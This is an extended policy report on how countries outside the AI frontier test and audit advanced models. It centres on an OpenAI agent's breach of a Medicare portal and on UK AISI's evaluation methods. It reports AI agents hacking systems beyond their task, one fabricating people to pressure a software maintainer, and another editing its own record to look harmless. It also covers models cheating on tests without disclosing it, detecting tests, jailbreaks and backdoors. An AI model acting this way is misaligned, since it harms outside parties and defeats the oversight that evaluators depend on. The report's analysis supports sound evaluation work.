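# The role of non-frontier countries in evaluating and auditing advanced AI systems

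## Which countries are outside the frontier, and what evaluation and auditing mean

A few companies in the United States and China build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and people almost everywhere use those models or live with their effects. Other governments have started to test the models and check the companies behind them, and some people want these governments to referee any future deal between the two countries. All of this work involves systems that someone else built, owns and can switch off. An incident in Australia in 2026 shows what that is like in practice.

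### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps by itself, and this one did so by searching the web and sending commands to other computers. It was researching public spending on medicine in an internal OpenAI test, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

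Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events using emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, whose server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. Through this flaw the agent listed the server's files and read some of its code and configuration. It also wrote a small test file there and opened it again to check that this had worked.

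The damage was slight. The portal holds only aggregated figures on health care use, with no individual claims or medical histories, according to Defence Minister Richard Marles in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Australian government was angry about how it found out. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, during a review of past agent runs. Another four weeks passed before 10 September, when the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, as HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety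 standards and criminal penalties* notes.

So Australia depended on OpenAI both to detect the intrusion, which the government's own monitoring had missed, and to report it. OpenAI chose when to do so and whom to tell. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it. The government was also responsible for some of the delay. Staff did not see OpenAI's email until the following afternoon, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government body responsible for studying and testing advanced AI.

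McGuirk (2026), in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, finds it unclear whether the intrusion broke any Australian law. HeadTopics, a reposting site, says it broke none, but the same page says the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation does not establish that no crime took place. The government has since accepted eighteen recommendations from a rapid review but has not released the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government plans a bill in 2027 to introduce mandatory reporting and a regulator that would run its own evaluations of models.

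Disclosure was worse in a German case. A swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki site in Germany earlier in 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story. OpenAI said in its defence that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

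Frontier countries are exposed too. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that agents also got into sites of the US commerce department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. But the US can do more in response than a country outside the frontier. In June 2026 it used an export-control directive to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user until the controls were lifted (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). Australia had no comparable power over OpenAI, and its prime minister telephoned Altman to express his "extreme concern".

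### Drawing the line

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *Policy Advisory* from Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework uses "frontier" similarly, to describe "the most advanced, cutting-edge AI models available". A frontier country is one whose own companies develop such models, currently the United States and China. Every other country is a non-frontier country, even if it has its own AI companies.

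That definition shifts as the frontier moves, so researchers who sort countries into datasets tend to want a fixed one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) takes its threshold from a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A jurisdiction is outside the frontier if no developer headquartered there had trained such a model by 30 July 2026, according to published third-party estimates.

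The relative and fixed tests can produce different results. Computing gets cheaper while the fixed threshold stays at 10^26 operations, so a French company could cross it and still be far behind the best American models. France would then be a frontier country under the fixed test but not the relative one. The relative test is better for most questions about evaluation, because the models people most want to check are the strongest available, regardless of how much computing their training used.

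"Middle power" is an even looser term. It means a non-frontier country with enough wealth, skill or diplomatic weight to influence others, but international relations scholars have never agreed on its boundaries. The policy analyst Anton Leicht applies it to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that a wealth test leaves out countries whose rules matter for other reasons, such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the paper's sample. They therefore ask whether a jurisdiction's market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate.

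Britain is the hardest country to place. The Indian Express describes it as "not home to any major AI developers", but Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. Its parent, Google, is based in California and has owned it since 2014. British law reaches DeepMind's offices and staff, while Australia has no comparable reach over OpenAI. But Google decides what to release and when, and it answers to the US government. The British government also acts like an outsider, in that its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gets models from Google, including the new Gemini 4 Argon, under the same kind of voluntary agreement that it has with other developers. Answering a question about access, AI Minister Kanishka Narayan spoke of being "reliant on someone else's technology". On this evidence, Britain belongs with the non-frontier countries, though if its government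 were willing, it could legislate for what happens inside DeepMind's London offices, an option that few of the others have.

France and Canada each have a domestic company that trains and releases general-purpose models, Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto. Schwab and colleagues treat the two countries as boundary cases and leave them outside the frontier, because both companies' estimated computing falls below the line. Brookings adds that Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia hardware, on Microsoft's money and customers, and on selling computing capacity in Europe. Producing several good models does not by itself put a country at the frontier. South Korea's science ministry, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Eight is impressive for the resources involved, but the Korean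 models still fall short of the best American and Chinese ones.

A country's status can also change. If Mistral caught up with the leading developers, France would have a frontier developer that it could regulate directly, but it would lose some of its standing as an impartial tester of other developers' models.

### Evaluation, audit and verification

People use these words interchangeably, and the confusion does harm, because each activity needs different access and catches different failures.

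An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what somebody can make it do. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people while it was testing their capabilities. Schwab and colleagues count nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. What an evaluation finds depends heavily on what the tester chooses to score. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that tests should examine the path an agent takes as well as the result it reaches. For example, a test that checked only whether the Medicare agent returned figures on medical spending could have given it full marks.

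An audit is an independent check of an organisation's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard. In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined how Services Australia and the financial crime agency AUSTRAC managed cyber security incidents. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that the audit found both agencies' arrangements "partly effective", and neither agency well placed to keep running or to recover after a major breach. Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations. The ANAO's summary also shows why independence matters, because it cites a survey in which 82 per cent of government entities said they had an incident response plan, but those entities were assessing themselves. An audit of OpenAI would work the same way, checking the company against its published safety commitments or a legal standard.

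Verification is a check that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. For example, states without nuclear weapons promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make them, and they declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors then visit the plants, measure the material and compare the result with the declaration. Unlike an auditor, who can work with a company that wants a clean report, a verifier has to plan for a party that may be cheating and convince the other parties, who may not trust the verifier either.

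The Medicare case shows why the choice between evaluation and auditing matters. The model was an internal prototype, and the breach happened during OpenAI's own testing. A foreign institute with pre-release access (permission to test a model before the public gets it) would normally receive the model shortly before launch, which would have been too late. An auditor could have asked how OpenAI confines its agents during tests, how soon anyone reads the logs, and whom the company calls when it finds something. Testing finished models is the wrong way to address harm from inside the laboratory, or at least not enough on its own.

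### Why outsiders might have a role

Four arguments recur for giving non-frontier countries a part in this work. Each depends on conditions that its supporters do not always spell out.

The plainest is exposure to harm. A small number of developers take the decisions and the risks land globally. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children: whether a model can produce them is a matter of its training data and safety tuning, and the images can then appear wherever the model reaches. For exposure to justify testing, however, the test has to change something. Either the developer repairs the model, or the exposed country learns enough to protect itself. Otherwise the money might do more good elsewhere. The Medicare portal was an old system, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to move to a better-protected platform, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks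 Medicare web portal* reports. That repair needed no access to any model. (Leicht would have these countries concentrate on how models are deployed, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends strategies for more national control over AI.)

Independence is a stronger argument, I think it fair to say on the evidence of 2026, and also a more fragile one.

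OpenAI's handling of the Australian and German cases is a reason to want someone other than the developer to test its models. The developer's home government is an imperfect substitute because it has a stake in its companies' success. Donald Trump, for example, used his speech at the United Nations in September to attack calls for a brake on AI. The case for outside testers holds only if they can get the model and publish bad news without the consent of those they are checking. The Indian Express cites reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. Those reports support the case for independence and show how little of it there is. Outside governments also have their own interests. Australia wants AI investment, and a government courting a company may be reluctant to embarrass it.

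The legitimacy argument concerns who should have a say, regardless of the quality of the testing. On 21 September 2026 Australia joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call for control of frontier models, initiated by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister. Three days later Albanese told the General Assembly that countries should shape AI development "rather than be passively shaped by it". This argument depends on broad participation, which has been uneven. Schwab and colleagues examined the eleven states from outside the Council of Europe that negotiated its 2024 treaty on AI. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income OECD members. None were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. A board of wealthy middle powers would still leave most of the world's population without a say, and even a fully representative board would need competent testers before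 anyone should rely on its findings.

Local knowledge is the narrowest of the four arguments and perhaps the easiest to defend. In The Medical Republic's *AI leadership late, but welcome, says healthcare expert*, Professor Coiera points out that a model working from Australian guidelines would answer a parent's question about vaccination differently from one working from American guidelines. He is arguing for locally relevant models, but his example also applies to testing, since a tester in California might mark the American answer correct. The argument holds only for failures that vary from place to place. Errors of language, law and medical practice often do, but the ability to break into a badly configured server does not, so an Australian tester has no natural advantage in measuring it.

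### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Governments began building institutions for this work in November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. That led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China, which had signed the Bletchley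 declaration, was not a founding member, so the Network began with nine members from outside the frontier and one of the two frontier countries. Australia joined without an institute of its own and announced one a year later.

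## How a government institute tests a model it did not build

Britain's institute, UK AISI, is the easiest to learn from because it publishes its methods and many of its results, and in August 2026 it published a long account of a test that went wrong. Within months of its founding, it began testing models before their release. In late 2024 it published two pre-release tests run jointly with its American counterpart, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

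Its test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows most of the steps.

### From access to publication

The institute needs developers' permission to test their models, which it gets through voluntary arrangements. Outside pressure can interrupt these arrangements, if the 2026 reports about the White House and British access are right. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Good relations with the companies give it access that ordinary customers don't have. It can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking, and it sometimes receives several versions of a model during development.

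The institute then has to choose which dangers to test for. It works on cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, persuasion, and the possibility that a model would sabotage safety research. The published Mythos test covered cyber attacks, which are unusually easy to score because an agent either retrieves the protected data or doesn't. Biology is harder to test because testers don't want a test subject to finish making something dangerous. The institute's 2026 posts discuss cyber attacks far more often than biology, but I wouldn't take that to mean cyber attacks are the greater danger.

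The testers build two kinds of task. The short ones are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the agent has to find a weakness in a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 95 of them, in four tiers of difficulty. Each tests one skill at a time, but a real intrusion takes dozens of linked actions across many machines, so the institute also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. The testers count the steps a model completes, so it can earn partial credit for an unfinished attack.

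Testers must next draw out what the model can do, and how they do this can change the result as much as the choice of task does. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools or stopped it too early. They measure the length of an attempt in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that developers charge for. Each attempt at The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* predicts better scores with a higher one.

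For the short tasks, the institute sometimes limits every model to 2.5 million tokens instead. This understates what the newest models can do, but it lets the institute compare them with older ones. It helps to check which budget a UK AISI figure is based on before quoting it.

Models also behave differently from one attempt to the next, so the testers repeat the task. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Anthropic then supplied a newer version of Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in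 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the model's ability doubled in a month. If both versions had the same underlying success rate, a gap of three or more would still occur by chance about 37 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). Results on Cooling Tower also improved, so some improvement in ability is likely, but its size is uncertain.

Small differences between models deserve even less weight. Digital Watch reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, while the institute's May post reports three. On expert-level short tasks, Mythos Preview scored 73 per cent in the April post. Digital Watch reports a later test on an "advanced suite", in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on which Mythos figure is used.

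### Measuring against people

A score of 22 steps means little to a minister, so the institute compares models with human experts. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. It has timed experts on just over a third of the short tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.

The institute uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80 per cent reliability and 2.5 million tokens. The institute then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, or grew a bit less than threefold each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth each year.

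Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and the method started to break down. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the institute could tell that the horizon was long but not how long. It was also unsure whether the two models marked a faster trend or a one-off jump.

### Safeguards, private findings and the public version

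The tests described so far measure capability. A separate team tests safeguards by trying to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Its main aim is to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government release from December 2025, reports that the time needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The team still found a way past the protections of every system it tested.

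Developers have the most to gain from cooperating on safeguard tests. A company can fix a bypass before launch, but it can't easily remove general programming skill from a model it wants to sell to programmers. Narayan, the AI minister, describes the work as finding vulnerabilities with the developers and fixing them before wide use.

Governments also see findings early. The prime minister received the institute's December 2026 results before he gave a speech on AI, a day ahead of publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models tested, had already been on sale for two weeks, though OpenAI says the institute tested a pre-release version. If so, the developer could have learned of the danger in time to act on it, while the public read about it only after the release.

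No stage of this ends in a pass or a fail. The institute reports what it found, and the company decides whether to release.

### The July runs

On 28 July 2026, security staff at UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a routine cyber test. According to its *Incident Report*, testers were comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. They had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

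Schwab and colleagues count 19 unsanctioned actions by agents, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. The institute shut down every run within an hour of the alert and has found no real-world harm, although it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being careful.

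Most of the actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

Even so, "one in five" is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this, because it assumes the runs were independent and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, as well as accounts and material that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single long effort by one agent.

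By its own account, the institute was responsible for much of this. OpenAI's description of the same runs notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules. A sceptic could fairly add that the testers also asked for a break-in, removed the filters and gave the agents internet access.

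But the sceptic has to explain the other runs, where agents had all they needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside it. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, yet when people publicly challenged one agent's contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. I think the July runs are good evidence that these models can behave this way, but very weak evidence of how often they would do so elsewhere. The institute is similarly cautious and doesn't know whether or when the agents understood that the people were real.

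After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring of tests, and revised how it designs them. Any country starting an institute also risks harming people abroad who never agreed to take part in its tests, and it would probably begin with less experience than the British had.

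### Repeating the failure in simulation

The institute's next test of this behaviour drew on what it knew from earlier incidents, and this time nothing was live. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, testers gave it a security task inside a closed simulation that also contained imitation internet targets outside the task's scope. They again switched off the cyber classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results: the model carried out a complete out-of-scope attack on the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust.)

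GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as permission, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply.

This test addresses part of the sceptic's case about July. The institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, and GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked the simulated internet. Unclear instructions therefore can't be the whole explanation, though they may be a large part of it, since the attacks were only occasional, which suggests that clearer wording helped.

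Another reason to be cautious about the 29.2 per cent figure is that *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong forum post from the model's launch, put the rate in UK AISI's test at up to 12 per cent when the scope was ambiguous. The two numbers may come from different set-ups or ways of counting, and I have not seen anyone reconcile them. The ranking of the three models is more useful than any one percentage because all three were tested in the same exercise.

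### Five months to build, solved at first use

The institute had acknowledged in April that its ranges were too easy because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It responded with Zero Energy, a simulated research company with separate networks, stronger access controls, automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

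The UK cybersecurity test took five months to design, build and secure, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time it was used. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, told TRT Haber that his staff had expected this series of tests to last much longer.

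Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the cyber range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that reached the end, and an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. With only 12 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate extends down to about 74 per cent.

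News reports also made the feat look faster than it typically was. The Jakarta Post gives a little over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and TRT Haber adds a cost of $50, both presumably for the quickest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Even the slower times are a problem for an institute that spends five months building a test.

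A set-up error also inflated the models' results by giving them more initial access to the internal network than the designers had intended, although they still had no login details. The result therefore shows what a model can do once it has a foothold in the network. The institute plans a version with a second starting point outside the network.

### What the results cannot show

The institute calls the Zero Energy result a floor. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that it does not prove AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". Both can be right, because the result is a floor for the models' ability but not for the success of a real attack. The models could probably do more with a bigger budget, better tools or a human helper. But a real company may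 have security staff who notice an intruder and remove it, and Zero Energy had none.

The simulated network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that accumulates in a working organisation. Such equipment may make real networks easier to attack, and Haigh thinks the simulated network was perhaps better protected than many live ones.

Switching off the safeguards creates a different gap, because the results describe a model that the public can't buy. OpenAI says the version on sale has tighter protections against dangerous cyber requests. I think the tests are still relevant, because they show a government how much depends on safeguards that can fail or be absent. The institute has found a bypass for every system whose safeguards it attacked, a thief who stole a model could remove its filters, and developers run their own models internally without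 all of the public safeguards, as OpenAI was doing when its agent entered the Medicare site.

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which the institute names as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra result. In an experiment that UK AISI reported in April 2026, an agent in a supposedly anonymous test environment worked out the institute's name, inferred who its operator was and pieced together a timeline of some of the research. Nobody knows which way this awareness biases the results. A model might attack more freely than it would outside if it treats the environment as fake, or behave better if it detects that it is being watched.

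In July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating in its cyber tests had tried to exploit the task or its environment instead of solving the task. The models did not reliably disclose this when asked, and their written reasoning often showed no sign of it. Unless evaluators read the records of the runs, they can mistake cheating for skill.

Test results that suggest a model is safe are therefore harder to trust than results that show it is dangerous. A completed attack proves the ability exists, once testers have ruled out cheating, but a model that fails may lack the ability, have run out of tokens, or have deliberately underperformed. Reassuring results also go out of date. To the public, the two versions of Mythos Preview were the same product, but one finished a cyber range that the other did not.

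### The other institutes

UK AISI's output is not typical of non-frontier countries. The table covers eight countries and the EU AI Office, the European Commission department that oversees general-purpose models. The third column is based on each body's stated remit, and a body with a remit to test models may not have tested any.

| Country or body | Host | What it tests or studies | What it has published |
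|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | Safety of systems built on language models | Guides to safety evaluation and to red teaming (2024) |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory | Technical failure, misuse and loss of control | Contributions to the Network's joint tests |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Testing methods; failures of language and culture | Joint-test reports, including tests across several languages |
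| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Mostly funds research, through the institute CIFAR and the National Research Council | Funded research; contributions to joint tests |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Capabilities, risks and harms of new systems | Cooperation agreement with UK AISI (May 2026) |
| France | INESIA, a grouping of existing state bodies with no separate legal identity | Security risks; reliability of models | Contributions to joint tests |
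| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry, with work spread across universities | Bias, deepfakes and other risks in Indian conditions | Research projects by partner universities |
| Kenya | The ICT ministry; no separate institute when the Network began | Swahili performance, in joint tests | National AI strategy (2025) |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act | Code of practice for developers (2025) |

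None of the nine appears to have published its own pre-release test of a frontier model. An institute could be testing under a confidentiality agreement without disclosing it, and the EU AI Office in particular has legal reasons to keep a company's information private. Such a test may be useful to the government that ran it, but it does little to support the exposure and legitimacy arguments if nobody outside can read it.

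Not all nine set out to do what the British institute does, so it would be unfair to judge them all by its standard. Canada mainly funds other people's research, and the EU AI Office is a regulator. Singapore's work on languages and Kenya's part in the Swahili tests fit the local-knowledge argument better than any of the hacking results above, and a model's mistakes in Swahili are worth finding even after release. Australia is most obviously moving towards the British approach. Its agreement with UK AISI covers good practice in evaluation and sharing research findings, and its planned regulator would also test models.

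An institute can also test some advanced models without the developer's consent. Some companies, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone with enough computing power can download and test them. UK AISI and its American counterpart tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 this way in July 2026 and found it behind the leading closed American models at cyber tasks. An institute that tests only open models, however, learns about new capabilities later. UK AISI found that two other recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

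## Who grants access to models, and who can withdraw it

Anyone can test an open model, but a closed one stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders see only what the developer allows. How much they see determines which questions they can answer. Until 2026, developers decided how much access to give more or less on their own. Then the US government intervened, and British testers' access arrangement, which rested on goodwill, quickly lapsed.

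### Six levels of access

Researchers usually describe access in terms borrowed from software testing. A black-box tester sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs, a white-box tester can inspect everything inside it, and grey-box access lies somewhere between. Definitions vary, so it is safer to ask exactly what the tester received than to rely on the label. For example, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's written reasoning as part of black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts it as grey-box.

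The lowest level of access is the public interface, the chat window or paid connection that ordinary customers use. Testers can use it to find out what a member of the public could get from a product today, so any danger they find is already available to customers. American government auditors used it in spring 2026 to get past the safeguards of four popular chatbots, though MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* notes that they ran too few trials to compare the products. Testers can't use the public interface to learn what a model could do if it stopped refusing, and limits on the number of requests may keep them from collecting enough attempts.

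A pre-release interface gives testers the same view while the developer can still fix problems. The EU's code of practice for developers treats giving testers at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues find that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they catch mainly the obvious problems. During a longer window, however, the developer may keep changing the model, leaving the tester with results for a version that nobody will use.

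However long testers have access to a model, they can't establish through queries alone that a failure is absent. This is the main point of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). A language model accepts so many possible inputs that testers can only sample them, and some failures occur only on rare inputs. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Testers can prove that a backdoor exists if they happen on its trigger, but not finding one is weak evidence that the model has none.

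*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs, at minimum, the ability to query the system. Queries test the system itself rather than a description of it, and they work on any kind of model. The paper also considers when an auditor needs stronger access, so the two papers are closer in position than their titles suggest. But its claim that query results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice is now harder to defend, because models can sometimes detect tests.

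Developers can also remove the safeguards for testers, either by switching off the filters on inputs and outputs or by supplying a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. Testers can then separate what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent, as UK AISI does in its cyber tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the British and American institutes details of how their safeguards work, including known weaknesses and the scores that filters assign. This access still doesn't let testers determine whether the model is deliberately underperforming, or what it could do if a thief or a customer retrained it.

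Reasoning traces, the text a model writes to itself while it works, help explain why it did something. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated UK AISI's July cyber test in simulation and read the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A list of its actions would have shown none of this. The traces are still not conclusive, because a model's stated reason may not be what drove it.

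A tester has the logs of its own runs, but the developer has the logs of the model's other activity. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives an outside regulator who arrives after an incident as the standard example of an investigator with black-box access. Such an investigator can't get further unless whoever holds the model cooperates. Australia was in that position after the Medicare breach.

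Some developers have let outsiders see the probability that a model assigned to each word it produced, which helps testers measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, but can calculate the answer's probability directly from the word probabilities. These probabilities can also reveal details of the model's design, which is one reason companies hesitate to share them.

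Access to the weights lets testers calculate much of what they would otherwise have to guess. One technique uses gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output, so that a program can search for a harmful prompt step by step. Testers can also look at the model's internal state. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. By querying the model, testers could only collect examples of flattery. Finding no trace in the internal state of whether the user was conservative or liberal would be much better evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to suit the user's politics.

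Fine-tuning, or training a model further on new examples, can bring out dangerous knowledge that earlier training had only hidden. Researchers have used it to undo almost all of some models' safety training with a small number of harmful examples. Fine-tuning a model and inspecting its internals are also the most promising ways to catch one that deliberately underperforms, though neither provides proof, because nobody can yet fully interpret a large model. Outsiders have had little chance to try these methods on the models that matter most. OpenAI has allowed some fine-tuning, but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received full white-box access to a closed model.

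The last level is access to internal documents and the people who wrote them. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access. It helps evaluators answer questions about the company more than the model, such as whether its own staff found a danger before release and how it confines agents during tests. It can also save testers weeks of work, because good fine-tuning settings take a long time to find and the developer already has them. Companies have shared little of this information. OpenAI gave METR, an American evaluation organisation, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, rather than the results themselves.

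Documents can't replace access to the model. A tester with the complete training data but no view of the model's internals would still find it very hard to detect a backdoor. An institute that wants to know how a model and its developer behave needs several of these levels of access at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* found in early 2026 that outsiders could often only query the model, at the developer's discretion.

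### From Mythos Preview to the June order

The first dispute of 2026 was over who could have a model that its developer considered too dangerous to sell. Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In April, under Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

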